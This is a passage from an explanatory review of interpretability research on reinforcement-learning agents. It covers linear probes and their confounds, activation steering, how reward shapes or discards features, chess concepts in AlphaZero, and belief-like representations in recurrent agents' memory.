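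A little algebra explains how the labels can make such a difference. Let m be +1 if a disc is "mine" and −1 if it is "yours", and let p be +1 if black is about to move and −1 if white is. The disc is black when m and p have the same sign. A linear probe for "black" would need a weighted sum am + bp + c with these properties:

- a + b + c > 0 and −a − b + c > 0, for the two cases in which the disc is black
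- a − b + c < 0 and −a + b + c < 0, for the two cases in which it is white

Adding the first two inequalities gives 2c > 0, and adding the other two gives 2c < 0, so no such sum exists. A linear probe for "black" could therefore fail even if the network encoded m and p perfectly. A nonlinear probe can combine the two, as the nonlinear probe in the 2022 experiment presumably did.

In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on Othello and found that all seven learned the board's layout and represented it with very similar features.

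Researchers probing an agent should try labels that fit the agent's point of view, such as "wall on the left", as well as labels like "wall to the north". If they try many sets of labels, one may score well by luck, so the best-scoring set needs to be tested on fresh data.

### Features that go together

A probe learns whichever direction best predicts its labels in the training data. If X and Y always occur together in that data, training does not determine which one the probe finds. This is a general problem, but it is worse with agents because the agent's policy determines which situations occur.

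A probe is likely to pick up the agent's choice of action instead of the feature it is meant to detect, as in the survival game. A simple check is to test the probe only on steps where the agent took the same action.

A policy can also make the state easier to predict by keeping the environment in a small part of its range. To test for this, Allchin froze the trained networks and probed them on data from random play. The probe now failed in ten tasks where it had succeeded only because of the agent's narrow behaviour, and succeeded in four where it had failed, so the total number of failures rose from 106 to 112. The agent's behaviour had therefore distorted some results but did not change the overall conclusion. Random play is an imperfect remedy, however, because it puts the network in situations the agent would normally avoid, where its activations may be unusual.

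Elapsed time is another likely confound. Doors open, scores rise and food runs out as an episode goes on, so a probe can predict all of these fairly well from elapsed time alone. Elapsed time is also easy to decode from many networks. In the Atari study, one network was trained without reward to tell apart moments in a boxing game. Probes decoded the on-screen clock from it with an F1 score of 0.79, but the boxers' positions with scores of only 0.04 to 0.19.

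*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) describes a control that would also work for agents. Its probes predict success from a language model's activations at different positions in its reasoning. Some positions have higher success rates than others, so a probe could beat chance by detecting position alone. To test for this, the researchers shuffled the labels among examples at the same position. For an agent, suppose a door is open by step 50 in 70% of episodes. Shuffling the labels at step 50 keeps the rate at 70% but randomizes which episodes are labeled open. A probe that relies only on time will do as well on the shuffled labels as on the real ones. In the language-model study, all 50 main probes did better on the real labels, by an average of 0.284 in AUROC for one model and 0.263 for the other.

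Researchers can also test the probe in environments it has not encountered, where accidental associations are less likely to hold. *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026), which studies robot-control models, goes further by deliberately changing the input. Suppose a probe is trained to report the position of the object the robot should pick up, and that object is always a red mug in the training data. The probe may only have learned to find red mugs. To check, researchers can change the instruction to "pick up the blue bowl", leave the scene unchanged, and see whether the probe gives the bowl's position without retraining. The paper calls success on this kind of test strong decodability.

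*Finding the estimate of the value of a state in RL agents* shows how easily a probe can settle on the wrong feature. Dumas, Laurito and colleagues wanted to find an agent's value estimate without using labels. Their agents played two-player Pong, where one player's gain is the other's loss, so a position worth v to one player is worth −v to the other. The researchers recorded a network's activations for the same moment from both players' perspectives and trained a probe to give two outputs that add up to zero. An extra training term kept the probe from outputting zero every time.

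The probe had some success finding value in the late layers of the critic, the part of the agent that learns to estimate it. In other layers, the probe found which side the ball was on or approaching. Like value, this feature can be +1 from one player's perspective and −1 from the other's, so it satisfied all the probe's conditions. In the policy network, the researchers could find a value estimate only by using the critic's outputs as labels.

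The experiment was exploratory, and the team did not measure how well the probes matched the critic's estimates or actual returns. Pong may also have been a poor choice, because the critic gave nearly even estimates until the ball had passed a player, which left little for a probe to find. But a labelled probe could just as easily confuse value with which side the ball was on if the two were correlated throughout the data.

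### Changing the activations

If a linear probe can decode a feature from a network's activations, that feature is available to anything else that learns from them. *Light-weight probing of unsupervised representations for Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, GX-Chen and colleagues, 2022) compared image networks trained on Atari footage without rewards. The more accurately a linear probe detected from a network's features whether a reward was occurring, the better agents later built on that network played. A successful probe does not show whether a trained agent uses a particular feature, and testing that requires an intervention.

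The usual intervention adds a multiple of the probe's direction d to the activations:

h′ = h + αd

In the earlier example, a two-activation layer had h = (2, 0.5), and the probe weights were (1, −1) for "predator" and (−1, 1) for "prey". Subtracting the predator weights from the prey weights gives the direction from predator to prey, (−2, 2). Adding α = 0.75 times this direction to h changes the activations to (0.5, 2). The predator score falls from 1.5 to −1.5, and the prey score rises from −1.5 to 1.5. If X is a quantity and the probe's estimate is v = w · h + b, adding (v′ − v)w/‖w‖² to h changes the estimate to v′, where ‖w‖² is the sum of the squared weights.

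If shifting the agent's activations along the probe's direction changes its behaviour as predicted, and by more than a random shift does, that is evidence that the agent uses the information the probe reads. The accompanying change in the probe's output is not evidence of this, because the shift guarantees it arithmetically.

A good prediction also distinguishes X from closely related variables. Suppose again that prey is worth eating only when the agent is hungry. After a shift from "predator" to "prey", the agent should stop running, then eat if it is hungry and stay put if it is well fed. If it eats in both cases, the direction probably encodes the action "eat" rather than the class "prey".

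Nanda and colleagues shifted Othello-GPT's activations so that a disc changed owner, then compared the network's predicted moves with the legal moves on the altered board. As predicted, the shift reduced the average number of errors, from 2.72 to 0.10. A more complicated method based on the nonlinear probe reduced it to 0.12. Bush and colleagues also intervened on their Sokoban agent.

Steering the Craftax agent by adding the probes' directions did not make it pursue other goals. The project then trained copies of the agent for another 50 million steps on other rewards, such as a reward only for killing cows, and transplanted the weights that had changed most into the original agent. Replacing between 500 and 50,000 of the 5 million weights was enough for the original to do as well on the new reward as the retrained copy. A small edit could therefore redirect the agent, but probing had not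 revealed where to make it. The project's tentative explanation is that the agent has separate reflexes for separate goals, and no single record of its current goal that an experimenter could overwrite.

Allchin's results fall in between. In seven agents that had learned to predict the true state as an extra training target, shifting the activations produced the predicted action in 32% to 68% of cases, compared with 0% to 21% for random shifts. He also tested five agents that had learned from reward alone to make a string of symbols end in 101. The probe could read the state well, although the agents played far from optimally. The shift worked in 4% to 47% of cases, compared with 4% to 7% for random shifts, and only three of the five agents responded clearly more to it than to a random shift. These five differed only in their random starting points, so even agents with the same training may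 differ in how much they use a feature.

The two unresponsive agents may still use the state, because a network may hold the same information in several places, and shifting one of them may not be enough to change the agent's behavior. Jiang demonstrates this for a related intervention, in which researchers delete the probe's direction from the activations and see whether performance suffers. Suppose a network stores a value y twice, as h = (y, y), and the probe reads the first copy. Deleting that copy leaves (0, y). The old probe no longer works, but a new one can read y from the second copy, and so can the rest of the network.

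Jiang deleted the direction a probe had found in small sequence models that had learned, from labels, to track quantities such as whether a count is odd or even. A newly trained probe was as accurate as the first. In one model, accuracy was 98.7% before the deletion and 98.8% after. The deletion also barely affected performance on two of the three tasks, although the models did depend on the information. Jiang showed this by removing one direction after another, training a new probe each time, until no probe could do better than chance or 100 directions had been removed. On those two tasks, the models then lost 78% to 98% of their accuracy above chance in nine out of ten combinations of task and architecture. Removing as many random directions reduced that accuracy by at most 4%.

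One trained model was an exception. Removing 23 directions reduced a new probe to chance, but the model still solved the task well. It may have kept the information in a nonlinear form that no linear probe can detect.

Whether a probe can read information from a network does not establish whether the network uses it. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied vision networks that count objects. The experiments replaced activations from one image with activations from another to see whether the answer changed. In the last layer, probes could read the count from the parts of the network that represented the objects, but replacing those activations did not affect the answer. In the middle layers, replacing them changed the answer, though probes found little information about the count there. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) reports similar cases in language models, where adding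 a vector to a model's activations made it perform a task even though the standard way of reading answers from its intermediate layers found nothing. In five of ten such cases, a nonlinear probe found nothing either.

A successful intervention can also mislead. Jiang points to earlier work in which an edit changed a model's output as a change in the feature would have, but through a pathway the model does not normally use. This is less likely when the shifts are small, the tests cover many different situations, and the predictions depend on context. For example, an agent that eats after the shift only when it is hungry is much harder to explain as an accident of the edit than one that simply stops running.

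## Which features reward produces and which it discards

Learning from reward corrects only a network's predictions or choices, without specifying what the network should encode. A feature grows stronger if those corrections happen to reinforce it.

### How an error in predicted return shapes a feature

After each step, a Q-learning network computes the error from the Q-learning rule:

δ = r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

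If δ is positive, the action went better than the network predicted. Suppose the last layer computes the Q-value as a weighted sum of features, Q = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + c. The correction then works backwards through the network:

1. Each output weight wᵢ changes in proportion to δhᵢ, so it grows if the feature hᵢ tends to be high when the prediction was too low.
2. The feature hᵢ receives the signal δwᵢ, which indicates whether a higher activation would have reduced the error. If wᵢ is zero, there is no signal.
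3. The weights that compute hᵢ change in proportion to that signal and to their own inputs. Earlier layers repeat the process.

Policy networks learn in much the same way. In *Unsupervisedly Learned Representations*, Nissani (2020) trained an agent whose value and policy networks shared every layer except the last. The value weights changed in proportion to δ∇V and the policy weights in proportion to δ∇log π(a | s), where ∇ denotes the effect of a small change in each weight. Actions that turned out better than expected became more likely. Both updates shaped the shared features.

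In a small example, an agent finds a key and a door, each red or blue, on a floor that is light or dark. All combinations are equally common. Opening the door gives a return of 1 if the key and door are the same colour and −1 if they aren't. Every prediction starts at zero, so the first errors equal the returns.

Let the floor feature be +1 for light and −1 for dark. Each kind of floor appears with as many matches as mismatches, so the feature's average product with the error is zero, and training does not consistently raise or lower its output weight. The same is true of the key's colour and the door's colour individually, although the return depends on both. No weighted sum of the two colours can predict the return, for the same reason that no weighted sum could recover an Othello disc's colour from its owner and the player to move.

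Two other features solve the problem:

| Key | Door | Return from opening | h₁: both red | h₂: both blue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | Red | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Red | Blue | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Blue | Red | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Blue | Blue | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The average product of h₁ and the first errors is 1/4, so the output weight of h₁ grows, as does the output weight of h₂. The network can learn Q = −1 + 2h₁ + 2h₂, which is correct in all four cases. Learning can also start from less precise features. If a unit happens to be slightly more active for matches, it gets a positive output weight, and the signal passed back then raises its activation for matches and lowers it for mismatches.

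The last layer can only form a weighted sum, so the layers below it have to put matches and mismatches on opposite sides of a straight boundary (here, h₁ + h₂ = 0.5). A linear probe on those layers' output could then detect a match, although the network was not explicitly trained to encode one. This pressure applies to the layer just before the output, and only to distinctions that the output depends on.

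Training can stop a network from using a feature it does not need without erasing that feature. Suppose the floor unit has a strength of 1 and starts with an output weight of 0.3. The unit adds errors to the predictions, so training reduces the output weight to zero. Training also weakens the unit, but the signal that does this fades along with the output weight. For a simple linear unit and small steps, the difference between the squares of the two numbers stays constant, so the unit's strength falls only to √(1 − 0.3²), or about 0.95. A probe could still read the floor colour almost perfectly, even though the network no longer uses it.

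Reward can discard a feature in a weak sense, by leaving it unused. The feature usually disappears entirely only if there is another cause, such as a shortage of units or another feature taking over its units.

### Which states an agent can treat alike

A state abstraction is a rule that sorts states into groups, so that an agent can treat all members of a group alike. Li, Walsh and Littman (2006), in *Towards a Unified Theory of State Abstraction for MDPs*, brought the many existing rules into one framework. Three of the conditions under which an agent might merge two states, s₁ and s₂, run from coarse to fine:

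| What the states share | Exact condition |
|---|---|
| Best action | The same action has the highest Q-value in both |
| All Q-values | Q(s₁, a) = Q(s₂, a) for every action a |
| Rewards and transitions | R(s₁, a) = R(s₂, a) for every action a, and a leads to each group of states with the same probability from both |

States that share rewards and transitions also share Q-values, because the Bellman equation computes Q-values from nothing else. States that share Q-values also share a best action, but states can share a best action and have different Q-values. In the three-cell corridor, going right is best everywhere. An agent that only has to act could therefore merge all three cells, but an agent that estimates Q-values has to keep them apart.

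Q-values can also agree when rewards and transitions differ. For example, suppose two rooms have one button each. The button in room A gives a reward of 0.9 and ends the episode. The button in room B gives no reward but leads to another room, where a button gives a reward of 1. With γ = 0.9, the buttons in rooms A and B both have a Q-value of 0.9. An agent could merge the two rooms without any error in its Q-values, but it could then no longer predict what either button does.

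Merging them would not prevent learning either. *Learning Manipulation Skills Via Hierarchical Spatial Attention* (2019) restates a theorem from the 2006 paper that Q-learning still converges to the correct values when it merges states that share all Q-values, if the agent keeps trying every action in every state and its corrections shrink at a suitable rate. Reward alone therefore guarantees only the two coarser kinds of distinction. Letcher and colleagues (2026) found a similar limit, showing that Q-values for one goal do not always determine where an action leads.

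*Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics* (2022) applies this idea to neural networks by treating a hidden layer as the abstraction and the layers after it as the value function. The match is loose because, as *Return-Based Contrastive Representation Learning for Reinforcement Learning* (2021) notes, learning features in a deep network is generally very different from sorting states into groups. Two states can have activations that are close without being equal, and a network may keep differences it doesn't need. The theory identifies which differences are unnecessary, but experiments are needed to find out which ones a network discards.

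Plots of a network's activations can suggest such grouping, but they are hard to interpret. McInroe, Spurrier and colleagues (2021), in *Analyzing the Hidden Activations of Deep Policy Networks*, trained a simulated robot arm to pick up an object. In the trained networks, moments with similar rewards had similar activations. An untrained network showed no such pattern when it received the camera images, but an untrained network did show it when its input came from a separate model that had learned to compress the images. The pattern therefore does not always come from reward. The reward also rose as the gripper approached the object, so a network that simply encoded the gripper's distance from the object would produce the same plot.

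### The win button

An extreme example of discarded features comes from a thought experiment in the online debate about Othello-GPT, in which a player in a modified version of Othello can press a button labelled "win" on the first move. An agent that always presses it collects the full reward and does not need to know anything about discs, legal moves or opponents, however rich the rest of the game is.

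Chess programs use endgame tables, which list the result of perfect play for every position with only a few pieces left. A program that looks up its moves in such a table plays these positions perfectly, although the table contains nothing resembling the concepts in a chess book.

As an argument about what reward requires, this seems to me hard to dispute.

It is a weaker guide to what a trained agent will contain. The agent may play thousands of ordinary games before it discovers the button. Once it always presses the button, its errors shrink towards zero, and so does any signal that could remove what it learned earlier. Most training also stops well short of perfection, and a large network has room for features it doesn't need. The 2026 studies of language models are consistent with this, since reinforcement learning mostly adjusted features that already existed in those models.

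The defender of the argument replied that developers often train a smaller, cheaper network to copy a large one. The copy only has to reproduce the large network's behaviour, so its training doesn't encourage features that are unnecessary for that behaviour. The disagreement is therefore mostly about how far training goes and how much spare capacity the network has. Both sides can accept that ordinary Othello requires an agent to represent a good deal of information about the board.

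### Odd digits and coloured shapes

Nissani trained an agent on a task that requires very little information about each picture. The agent saw a handwritten digit and had to pick it if it was odd and pass if it was even. It learned to do this with about 99% accuracy. Nissani then froze the layer that turns each picture into 300 activations and trained a linear classifier to name the digit from those activations. The classifier was right only about 72% of the time.

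A similar agent rewarded for naming the digit was right on 98% of unfamiliar pictures, about as good as a network of the same size trained on labels, so the architecture did not cause the problem.

The result suggests that the odd-or-even agent's features held a fair amount of information beyond whether a digit was odd, although Nissani concludes that they could separate odd digits from even ones "but, apparently, not much more". With only odd-or-even information, the classifier would have had to guess among five digits and would have been right about 20% of the time. Linear classifiers working from raw pixels typically identify about 90% of digits correctly, so the trained layer had made the digits harder to tell apart than they were in the input, without erasing the differences. Nissani reports no probe of the untrained layer, so it is unclear how much of this loss came from training.

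Granato, Cartoni and colleagues (2021), in *A Computational Model of Representation Learning in the Brain Cortex*, varied the influence of reward directly. Their model saw 64 images, one for each combination of four colours, four shapes and four sizes. It had to sort them by one of these properties, for example by giving the same response to everything red. A hidden layer of 10 or 50 units learned from a mixture of two rules:

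Δw = λ × (unsupervised update) + (1 − λ) × (reward update)

The unsupervised update helps the layer reproduce the images. The reward update reinforces random variations in the layer's activations that precede a better reward than expected. The researchers ran 1,016 simulations across five values of λ, from 1 (only the unsupervised update) to 0 (only the reward update).

The more the layer learned from reward, the worse the model reconstructed the images (r = 0.68). But increasing the share of training from reward automatically reduces the share that preserves the image, so reconstruction error could rise even if reward removed nothing.

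The reconstructed images are more convincing. After the model had learned to sort by colour, they were coloured blobs without a clear shape. After it had learned to sort by shape, they were standard shapes without their colour or size, and after sorting by size, they were colourless blobs of different sizes. The unsupervised rule was the same in all three tasks, so the differences must come from reward. When the layer learned only from reward, its representations collapsed to one for each required response, which amounts to merging images that share a best action. In one size-sorting simulation, it formed only three groups where the task needed four.

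With 10 hidden units, the average final reward was highest, at 0.92, when reward learning made up a large share of the hidden layer's learning. It was 0.90 when the layer learned only from reward and 0.81 when it did not learn from reward at all. With 50 units, the averages all lay between 0.92 and 0.95, presumably because a larger layer has room for irrelevant features as well as relevant ones. In this model, reward acts directly on the hidden layer and does not pass back through the output weights, so the results support the idea that reward selects features but don't test the gradient account itself.

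### Features that survive a change of goal

Discarded features start to matter when the agent gets a new goal. In *Investigating the Properties of Neural Network Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Miahi and colleagues (2022) trained agents to reach one fixed place in a small maze. They then froze the features and trained a new value network on top of them for each of 173 goal positions. For comparison, other agents learned each task from scratch.

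With ReLU, the standard activation function that replaces negative numbers with zero, features learned from reward alone did worse overall than starting from scratch. They often helped when the new goal was close to the old one and failed when it was far away. State abstraction is a likely explanation. Two places equally far from the old goal have the same value, so a network can give them similar activations. Their values stay similar if the new goal is near the old one. But if the new goal is next to one of the two places, their values are very different, and the new network has trouble telling them apart.

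The researchers measured this tendency with a score they call diversity. For each pair of states, let d_v be the difference between their values and d_s the distance between their activations, both as fractions of the largest in the data:

diversity = 1 − average of min(d_v / (d_s + 0.01), 1)

If two places have values that differ by 0.1 and activations that differ by 0.79, the ratio is 0.125. If their activations differ by only 0.09, the ratio is 1, which lowers the diversity score. A low score means that the activations follow the values closely and contain little other information.

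ReLU features with low diversity transferred poorly. FTA, another activation function, spreads each number over 20 bins and activates only a few of them. Every set of FTA features had a higher diversity score than any set of ReLU features, and FTA features transferred well even when the agent had learned from reward alone. A ReLU layer with as many outputs as the FTA layer behaved much like the smaller ReLU layer, so the number of features does not explain the difference. How much a network discards evidently depends on its design as well as its reward.

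The best features had moderate scores on most of the other properties. For example, they were neither extremely sparse nor extremely dense, and they tended to have similar activations for places one step apart. These are correlations across 150 sets of features, and the study did not change one property at a time. No set of frozen features beat learning from scratch when the new value function was linear. The features may have been convenient for computing the old goal's values, but a new goal needed further nonlinear processing.

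An earlier thesis, *Emergent Representations in Reinforcement Learning and Their Properties* (Wang, 2020), used linear probes to look for specific facts in agents' features. One agent was also trained to reconstruct the whole image of the maze. Its features contained enough information to redraw the image, but a linear probe recovered the agent's position from them less accurately than from features learned from reward alone. Probe scores did not consistently predict which features would transfer.

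Reward-trained features can be more reusable in a richer environment. Wang and colleagues trained Rainbow, an improved version of Q-learning, on the default modes of three Atari games. Its frozen features generally helped a new value network learn other modes of the same game, including a version of Freeway with heavier and faster traffic. With random features, the network mostly failed to learn. This was a milder test than moving the goal across a maze, because the modes of an Atari game have a lot in common. Rainbow also predicts the whole distribution of possible returns, which gives its features more to encode than the average return alone.

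### When reward is too weak a signal

A feature that would help the agent may still fail to appear, because reward evaluates only the action the agent took and often arrives late. Nissani's digit-naming agent needed 880 passes through the training pictures to reach an error rate of 0.4% on them, while the network trained with labels needed 42.

*Learning Generalizable Visual Representations via Interactive Gameplay* (Weihs, Kembhavi and colleagues, 2019) describes agents that played a form of hide-and-seek in realistic simulated homes. One agent hid an object, such as a tomato or a cup, and another had to find it. Reinforcement learning alone did not produce good image features, because the corrections were too noisy by the time they had passed back through the many image-processing layers. The researchers therefore added auxiliary objectives, such as predicting the next image, identifying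 the action that had caused a change, and predicting whether an action would succeed.

On six tests with simulated images, the resulting features did as well as or better than features from a network trained on 1.28 million labelled photographs. A linear classifier applied to the agent's memory identified with 71.5% accuracy whether an object was inside or behind a container, compared with 63.4% for the best alternative. Its accuracy in locating an object that had gone completely out of view was 64%, compared with 59.6%.

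These results do not show what reward produces by itself. The agent also learned to predict which parts of an image would change, which gave it a direct incentive to represent objects, and its architecture included a map of the places it had visited. The failed early attempts are more informative about reward, though they cover only one system and the training methods of 2019. The survival agent learned its image features from reward alone, but it had a much smaller network and much simpler pictures.

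### Chess concepts in AlphaZero

AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself, gets a much richer training signal than wins and losses alone. Before each move in training, it uses the known rules of chess to run 800 simulations of how the game might continue. Its network then learns to predict which moves the search favoured and who won the game. AlphaZero is therefore not a model-free agent, and its features reflect what the search found as well as the final reward.

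In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) looked for human chess concepts in AlphaZero's network, which was trained without human games and was not given the concepts. They took many of the concepts from the evaluation function of Stockfish 8, a conventional chess program, and wrote another 116 themselves, including forks and pins. They fitted linear probes to each of the network's 20 main layers at many stages of training. As controls, they probed the raw input and tried to predict random numbers.

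The scores at every stage were measured on the same set of positions from human games, so they are easier to compare across stages than the Sokoban agent's scores were.

Many concepts began getting easier to read from the network's activations after about 32,000 of the million training steps, when its choice of moves was also changing rapidly. Stockfish's overall evaluation was barely readable at first, but by 64,000 steps a probe on the tenth layer could predict it with an R² above 0.75. A second training run gave similar results.

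Early in training, the pieces each side had left were the main predictor of AlphaZero's own evaluation, and subtler concepts such as king safety and mobility became important later. We would expect this order from the gradient account, because an extra queen usually predicts the winner better than a slightly exposed king does, so learning its value removes more of the error.

Concepts also appeared at different depths. Probes detected whether the opponent was threatening checkmate more and more accurately in deeper layers, which the researchers take as evidence that the network looks at least one move ahead. In the well-trained network, however, probes for threats and for differences in material did best in an early layer and much worse in later ones. The network may have used this information for its next computation and then dropped it, or it may have encoded it in a nonlinear form. Probing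 only the last layer could therefore miss a concept that the network needed in earlier layers.

The features a network needs to encode depend on what the rest of the system does. McGrath and colleagues examined the positions where a probe's estimate of Stockfish's evaluation was furthest off. In all 12 where the estimate was too favourable to White, White could capture Black's queen. Stockfish can leave such captures out of its evaluation function because its search follows exchanges of pieces to the end. AlphaZero's search does not do this, so it is more useful for its network to take the capture into account.

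Some concepts remained hard to read throughout, especially those involving pawns. This may be a fault of the probes, which were designed to use few activations, while information about pawns is often spread across the board. The study also did not test whether AlphaZero used the concepts it found. Interventions are awkward in chess because concepts depend on each other. For example, a queen shielding its king cannot move out of danger without exposing the king to check.

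Searching a network for a list of human concepts can reveal only what people already know to look for. *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023) searched AlphaZero's activations for concepts without such a list. It found that AlphaZero's games contain features absent from human games, and four leading grandmasters studied positions chosen to illustrate the new concepts.

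## Estimates of hidden variables in the agent's memory

AlphaZero's network receives the full chess position as input, so it doesn't need to infer where the pieces are. Many agents observe only part of their environment and have to estimate the rest from earlier observations. The ideal estimate is called a belief. If training for reward improves a recurrent network's estimates, its memory state should come to contain something like the belief, even without an explicit training objective for it.

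### The belief and its update

The belief gives each state s a probability b(s), based on the history of observations and actions. After the agent takes action a and observes o′, Bayes' rule gives the new belief:

b′(s′) = p(o′ | s′) Σ p(s′ | s, a) b(s) / N

The sum over all previous states s predicts where the environment has probably moved. The factor p(o′ | s′) then gives more weight to the states that make the new observation likely. Dividing by N makes the probabilities add up to 1.

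In *Predictive Coding Enhances Meta-RL To Achieve Interpretable Bayes-Optimal Belief Representation*, Kuo, Dabney and colleagues (2025) tested agents on the Tiger task, a classic problem in which a tiger waits behind one of two doors and treasure lies behind the other. Opening the treasure door earns 10 points, and opening the tiger's door loses 100. The agent can also give up 1 point to listen for a noisy clue about where the tiger is.

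Suppose each clue is right 85% of the time and the tiger is initially equally likely to be behind either door. After one "left" clue, the probability that the tiger is on the left is 0.85. After a second "left" clue, it is (0.85 × 0.85) / (0.85 × 0.85 + 0.15 × 0.15), or about 0.97.

| Clues heard | Probability that the tiger is on the left | Expected reward for opening the right-hand door |
|---|---|---|
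| None | 0.5 | −45 |
| Left | 0.85 | −6.5 |
| Left, left | 0.97 | 6.7 |
| Left, left, right | 0.85 | −6.5 |

Opening the door is worth the risk only after two clues that agree. Kuo and colleagues also used a version in which the tiger can move, so older clues count for less than recent ones. If the tiger changes doors with a probability of 10% before each new clue, the sum in the update first lowers the probability from 0.85 to 0.78, and a second "left" raises it only to 0.95.

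The agent hears different clues in the second and fourth rows of the table but ends up with the same belief. From then on, each possible clue and reward has the same probability in both cases, because these depend only on where the tiger is and what the agent does. The best action is therefore also the same. In general, the Q-values of a history depend only on the belief it produces, so an agent that keeps the belief can forget the history.

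The agent can often forget more than that. If it also received noisy temperature readings, the full belief would include the temperature, but the agent could forget it because no reward would depend on it. An agent can also store the same information in another form. When the tiger stays put, the number of "left" clues minus the number of "right" clues determines the belief, so the agent can store that difference instead.

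### Information about the belief in Q-learning agents

Lambrechts, Bolland and Ernst (2022), in *Recurrent networks, hidden states and beliefs in partially observable environments*, trained recurrent Q-learning agents and compared their memory states with the belief. Their measure was mutual information, the average number of bits by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another:

I(m; b) = Σ p(m, b) log₂ [p(m, b) / (p(m) p(b))]

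Here m is the memory state, b is the belief, and the sum is over all pairs (m, b). If m and b are independent, the result is zero.

Mutual information measures relationships of every kind, whereas a linear probe detects only linear ones. Suppose an agent's memory in the Tiger task holds only the difference between the counts of the two kinds of clue, with every value from −3 to 3 equally common. This difference determines the belief, so the mutual information is as high as it can be. But the belief levels off near 0 and 1, so the best linear probe has an R² of only about 0.93.

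To estimate mutual information, the researchers trained a separate network to give a score T to pairs of memory states and beliefs. Some pairs came from the same moment, and others were shuffled. Training maximizes E_real[T] − log E_shuffled[e^T], which is a lower bound on the mutual information (after conversion to bits).

They used two kinds of task. In the T-Maze, the agent learns at the start whether the treasure is up or down at the far end of a corridor. It then has to walk 50 or 100 cells to the junction and turn toward the treasure. In a harder version, 30% of the agent's moves are random. In Mountain Hike, the agent crosses rough terrain and observes only a noisy measure of its altitude. In a variant, it also does not know which way it was facing at the start. The exact belief cannot be computed in Mountain Hike, so the researchers approximated it with a large sample of possible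 states.

They trained five types of recurrent network four times each. Mutual information rose during training in every task, and agents with more of it tended to earn higher returns:

| Task | Linear correlation with return | Rank correlation with return |
|---|---|---|
| T-Maze, 50 cells | 0.82 | 0.64 |
| T-Maze, 100 cells | 0.53 | 0.67 |
| T-Maze, 50 cells, random moves | 0.55 | 0.64 |
| Mountain Hike | 0.59 | 0.30 |
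| Mountain Hike, unknown direction | 0.60 | 0.62 |

In the 50-cell maze without random moves, no agent with less than 5 bits reached the maximum return. The best agents reached about 6.5 bits out of a possible 6.67, since there are 102 combinations of position and treasure location.

The 5-bit threshold seems odd because the agent can see when it has reached the junction, so it needs to remember only one bit, up or down, to act well. Nearly all the other bits concern its position in the corridor. An agent that estimates Q-values has a reason to track position, because each extra step multiplies the value of the treasure by 0.98. On the direct route, however, position equals the number of steps taken so far, so a step counter would be enough.

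The agent's behaviour also affects the measure. An agent that gets stuck near the start encounters few different beliefs, so its mutual information is low however good its memory is. This could explain part of the correlation with return. Lambrechts and colleagues therefore repeated the measurement on histories from other policies, including a completely random one. Mutual information still rose during training, although it was lower when the actions were more random. The random policy produces the same mix of histories at every stage of training, so the rise on those histories must come from changes in the network.

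The researchers then added variables that drifted at random and had no effect on reward, and gave the agent noisy observations of them. During training, information about the useful part of the belief increased, and information about the irrelevant variables decreased. In the T-Maze, both trends continued long after the agent's policy had become optimal. Some irrelevant information remained, however, and with four such variables, the memory state still contained more information about them than about the maze, because they varied so much more.

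This is a clearer case of discarding information than the key-and-door example, where the unused floor colour could survive training almost intact. The difference may be that a recurrent network mixes what it stores into every later memory state, so irrelevant observations can keep disturbing its Q-values until training filters them out.

### Beliefs about a missing reward

*Emergence of belief-like representations through reinforcement learning* (Hennig, Romero Pinto and colleagues, 2023) uses tasks from research on dopamine neurons, whose activity resembles the error in an animal's prediction of reward. A mouse smells an odour and usually receives a drop of liquid between 1.2 and 2.8 seconds later. The reward always comes in Task 1 but does not come in 10% of trials in Task 2, so a mouse that is still waiting in Task 2 cannot tell whether the reward is late or missing.

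In Task 2, the belief shifts toward a missing reward as the wait goes on. By the time half of all delivered rewards would have arrived, the probability that the current trial has no reward is 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5), or 0.18. It rises to 0.53 once 90% would have arrived, and is 1 after 2.8 seconds.

Hennig and colleagues trained recurrent networks with 50 units to predict value in these tasks, 12 networks for each. The networks chose no actions, so they correspond to only one part of an agent. The training target was a single number at each step, while the exact belief consisted of 25 probabilities, one for each stage a trial could be in. A linear probe nevertheless recovered much of the belief:

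| Task | R² before training | R² after training |
|---|---|---|
| 1: reward always comes | 0.38 | 0.61 |
| 2: reward sometimes missing | 0.41 | 0.67 |

The trained networks also reproduced a pattern in the mice's dopamine activity, in which responses to later rewards were weaker in Task 1 and stronger in Task 2. Exact beliefs would produce the same pattern, since by the time a late reward arrives in Task 2, the animal has begun to doubt that it will come.

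The researchers obtained similar results in another task, where rewards stayed small or large for five trials at a time. Between trials, the network they examined settled into one pattern of activations after small rewards and a different one after large rewards.

The networks may not have needed beliefs to predict value. In Task 2, networks with only two units predicted value accurately, but probes recovered beliefs from them much less well. Larger networks encoded more of the belief but predicted value no better, so the training target did not require the extra information.

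### Stored history or computed belief

The belief is a function of the history, so if an agent's memory recorded every observation and action, a powerful decoder could compute the belief from the recording even though the agent had never done so. High mutual information doesn't rule this out, because a complete recording would give the highest possible score.

Lambrechts and colleagues' results make it unlikely that the network records every observation, since a complete record would have included the irrelevant variables. But a network could keep only the relevant observations without combining them into probabilities.

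A linear probe is a stricter test, but Hennig and colleagues found that it can also recover beliefs from networks with suitably scaled random recurrent weights. They trained only the final weighted sum that predicts value, yet these networks predicted value nearly as well as fully trained ones. Each odour or reward sets off a long, fading pattern across the units, and weighted sums of many such patterns can imitate almost any signal that depends on recent events. The R² of about 0.4 before training came from networks without this scaling, so it understates how well beliefs can be decoded from a random memory.

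The trained and random networks differed in how their memory changed over time. After an odour in Task 2, the exact belief returns to "waiting for the next odour" within 15 steps of 0.2 seconds, because no reward can come later than that. After a reward, it returns in about 10 steps. Hennig and colleagues let each network settle, presented a single odour or reward, and counted the steps until the activations returned to their resting pattern. Every trained network took longer after an odour than after a reward. The best random networks took about 200 steps after an odour and, on average, just as long after a reward.

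Networks trained on Task 1, where the reward was never missing, all took longer to settle after an odour than any network trained on Task 2. Training had evidently fitted the timing of the memory to the task, but a network could return to rest at the right moment without having tracked the right probabilities.

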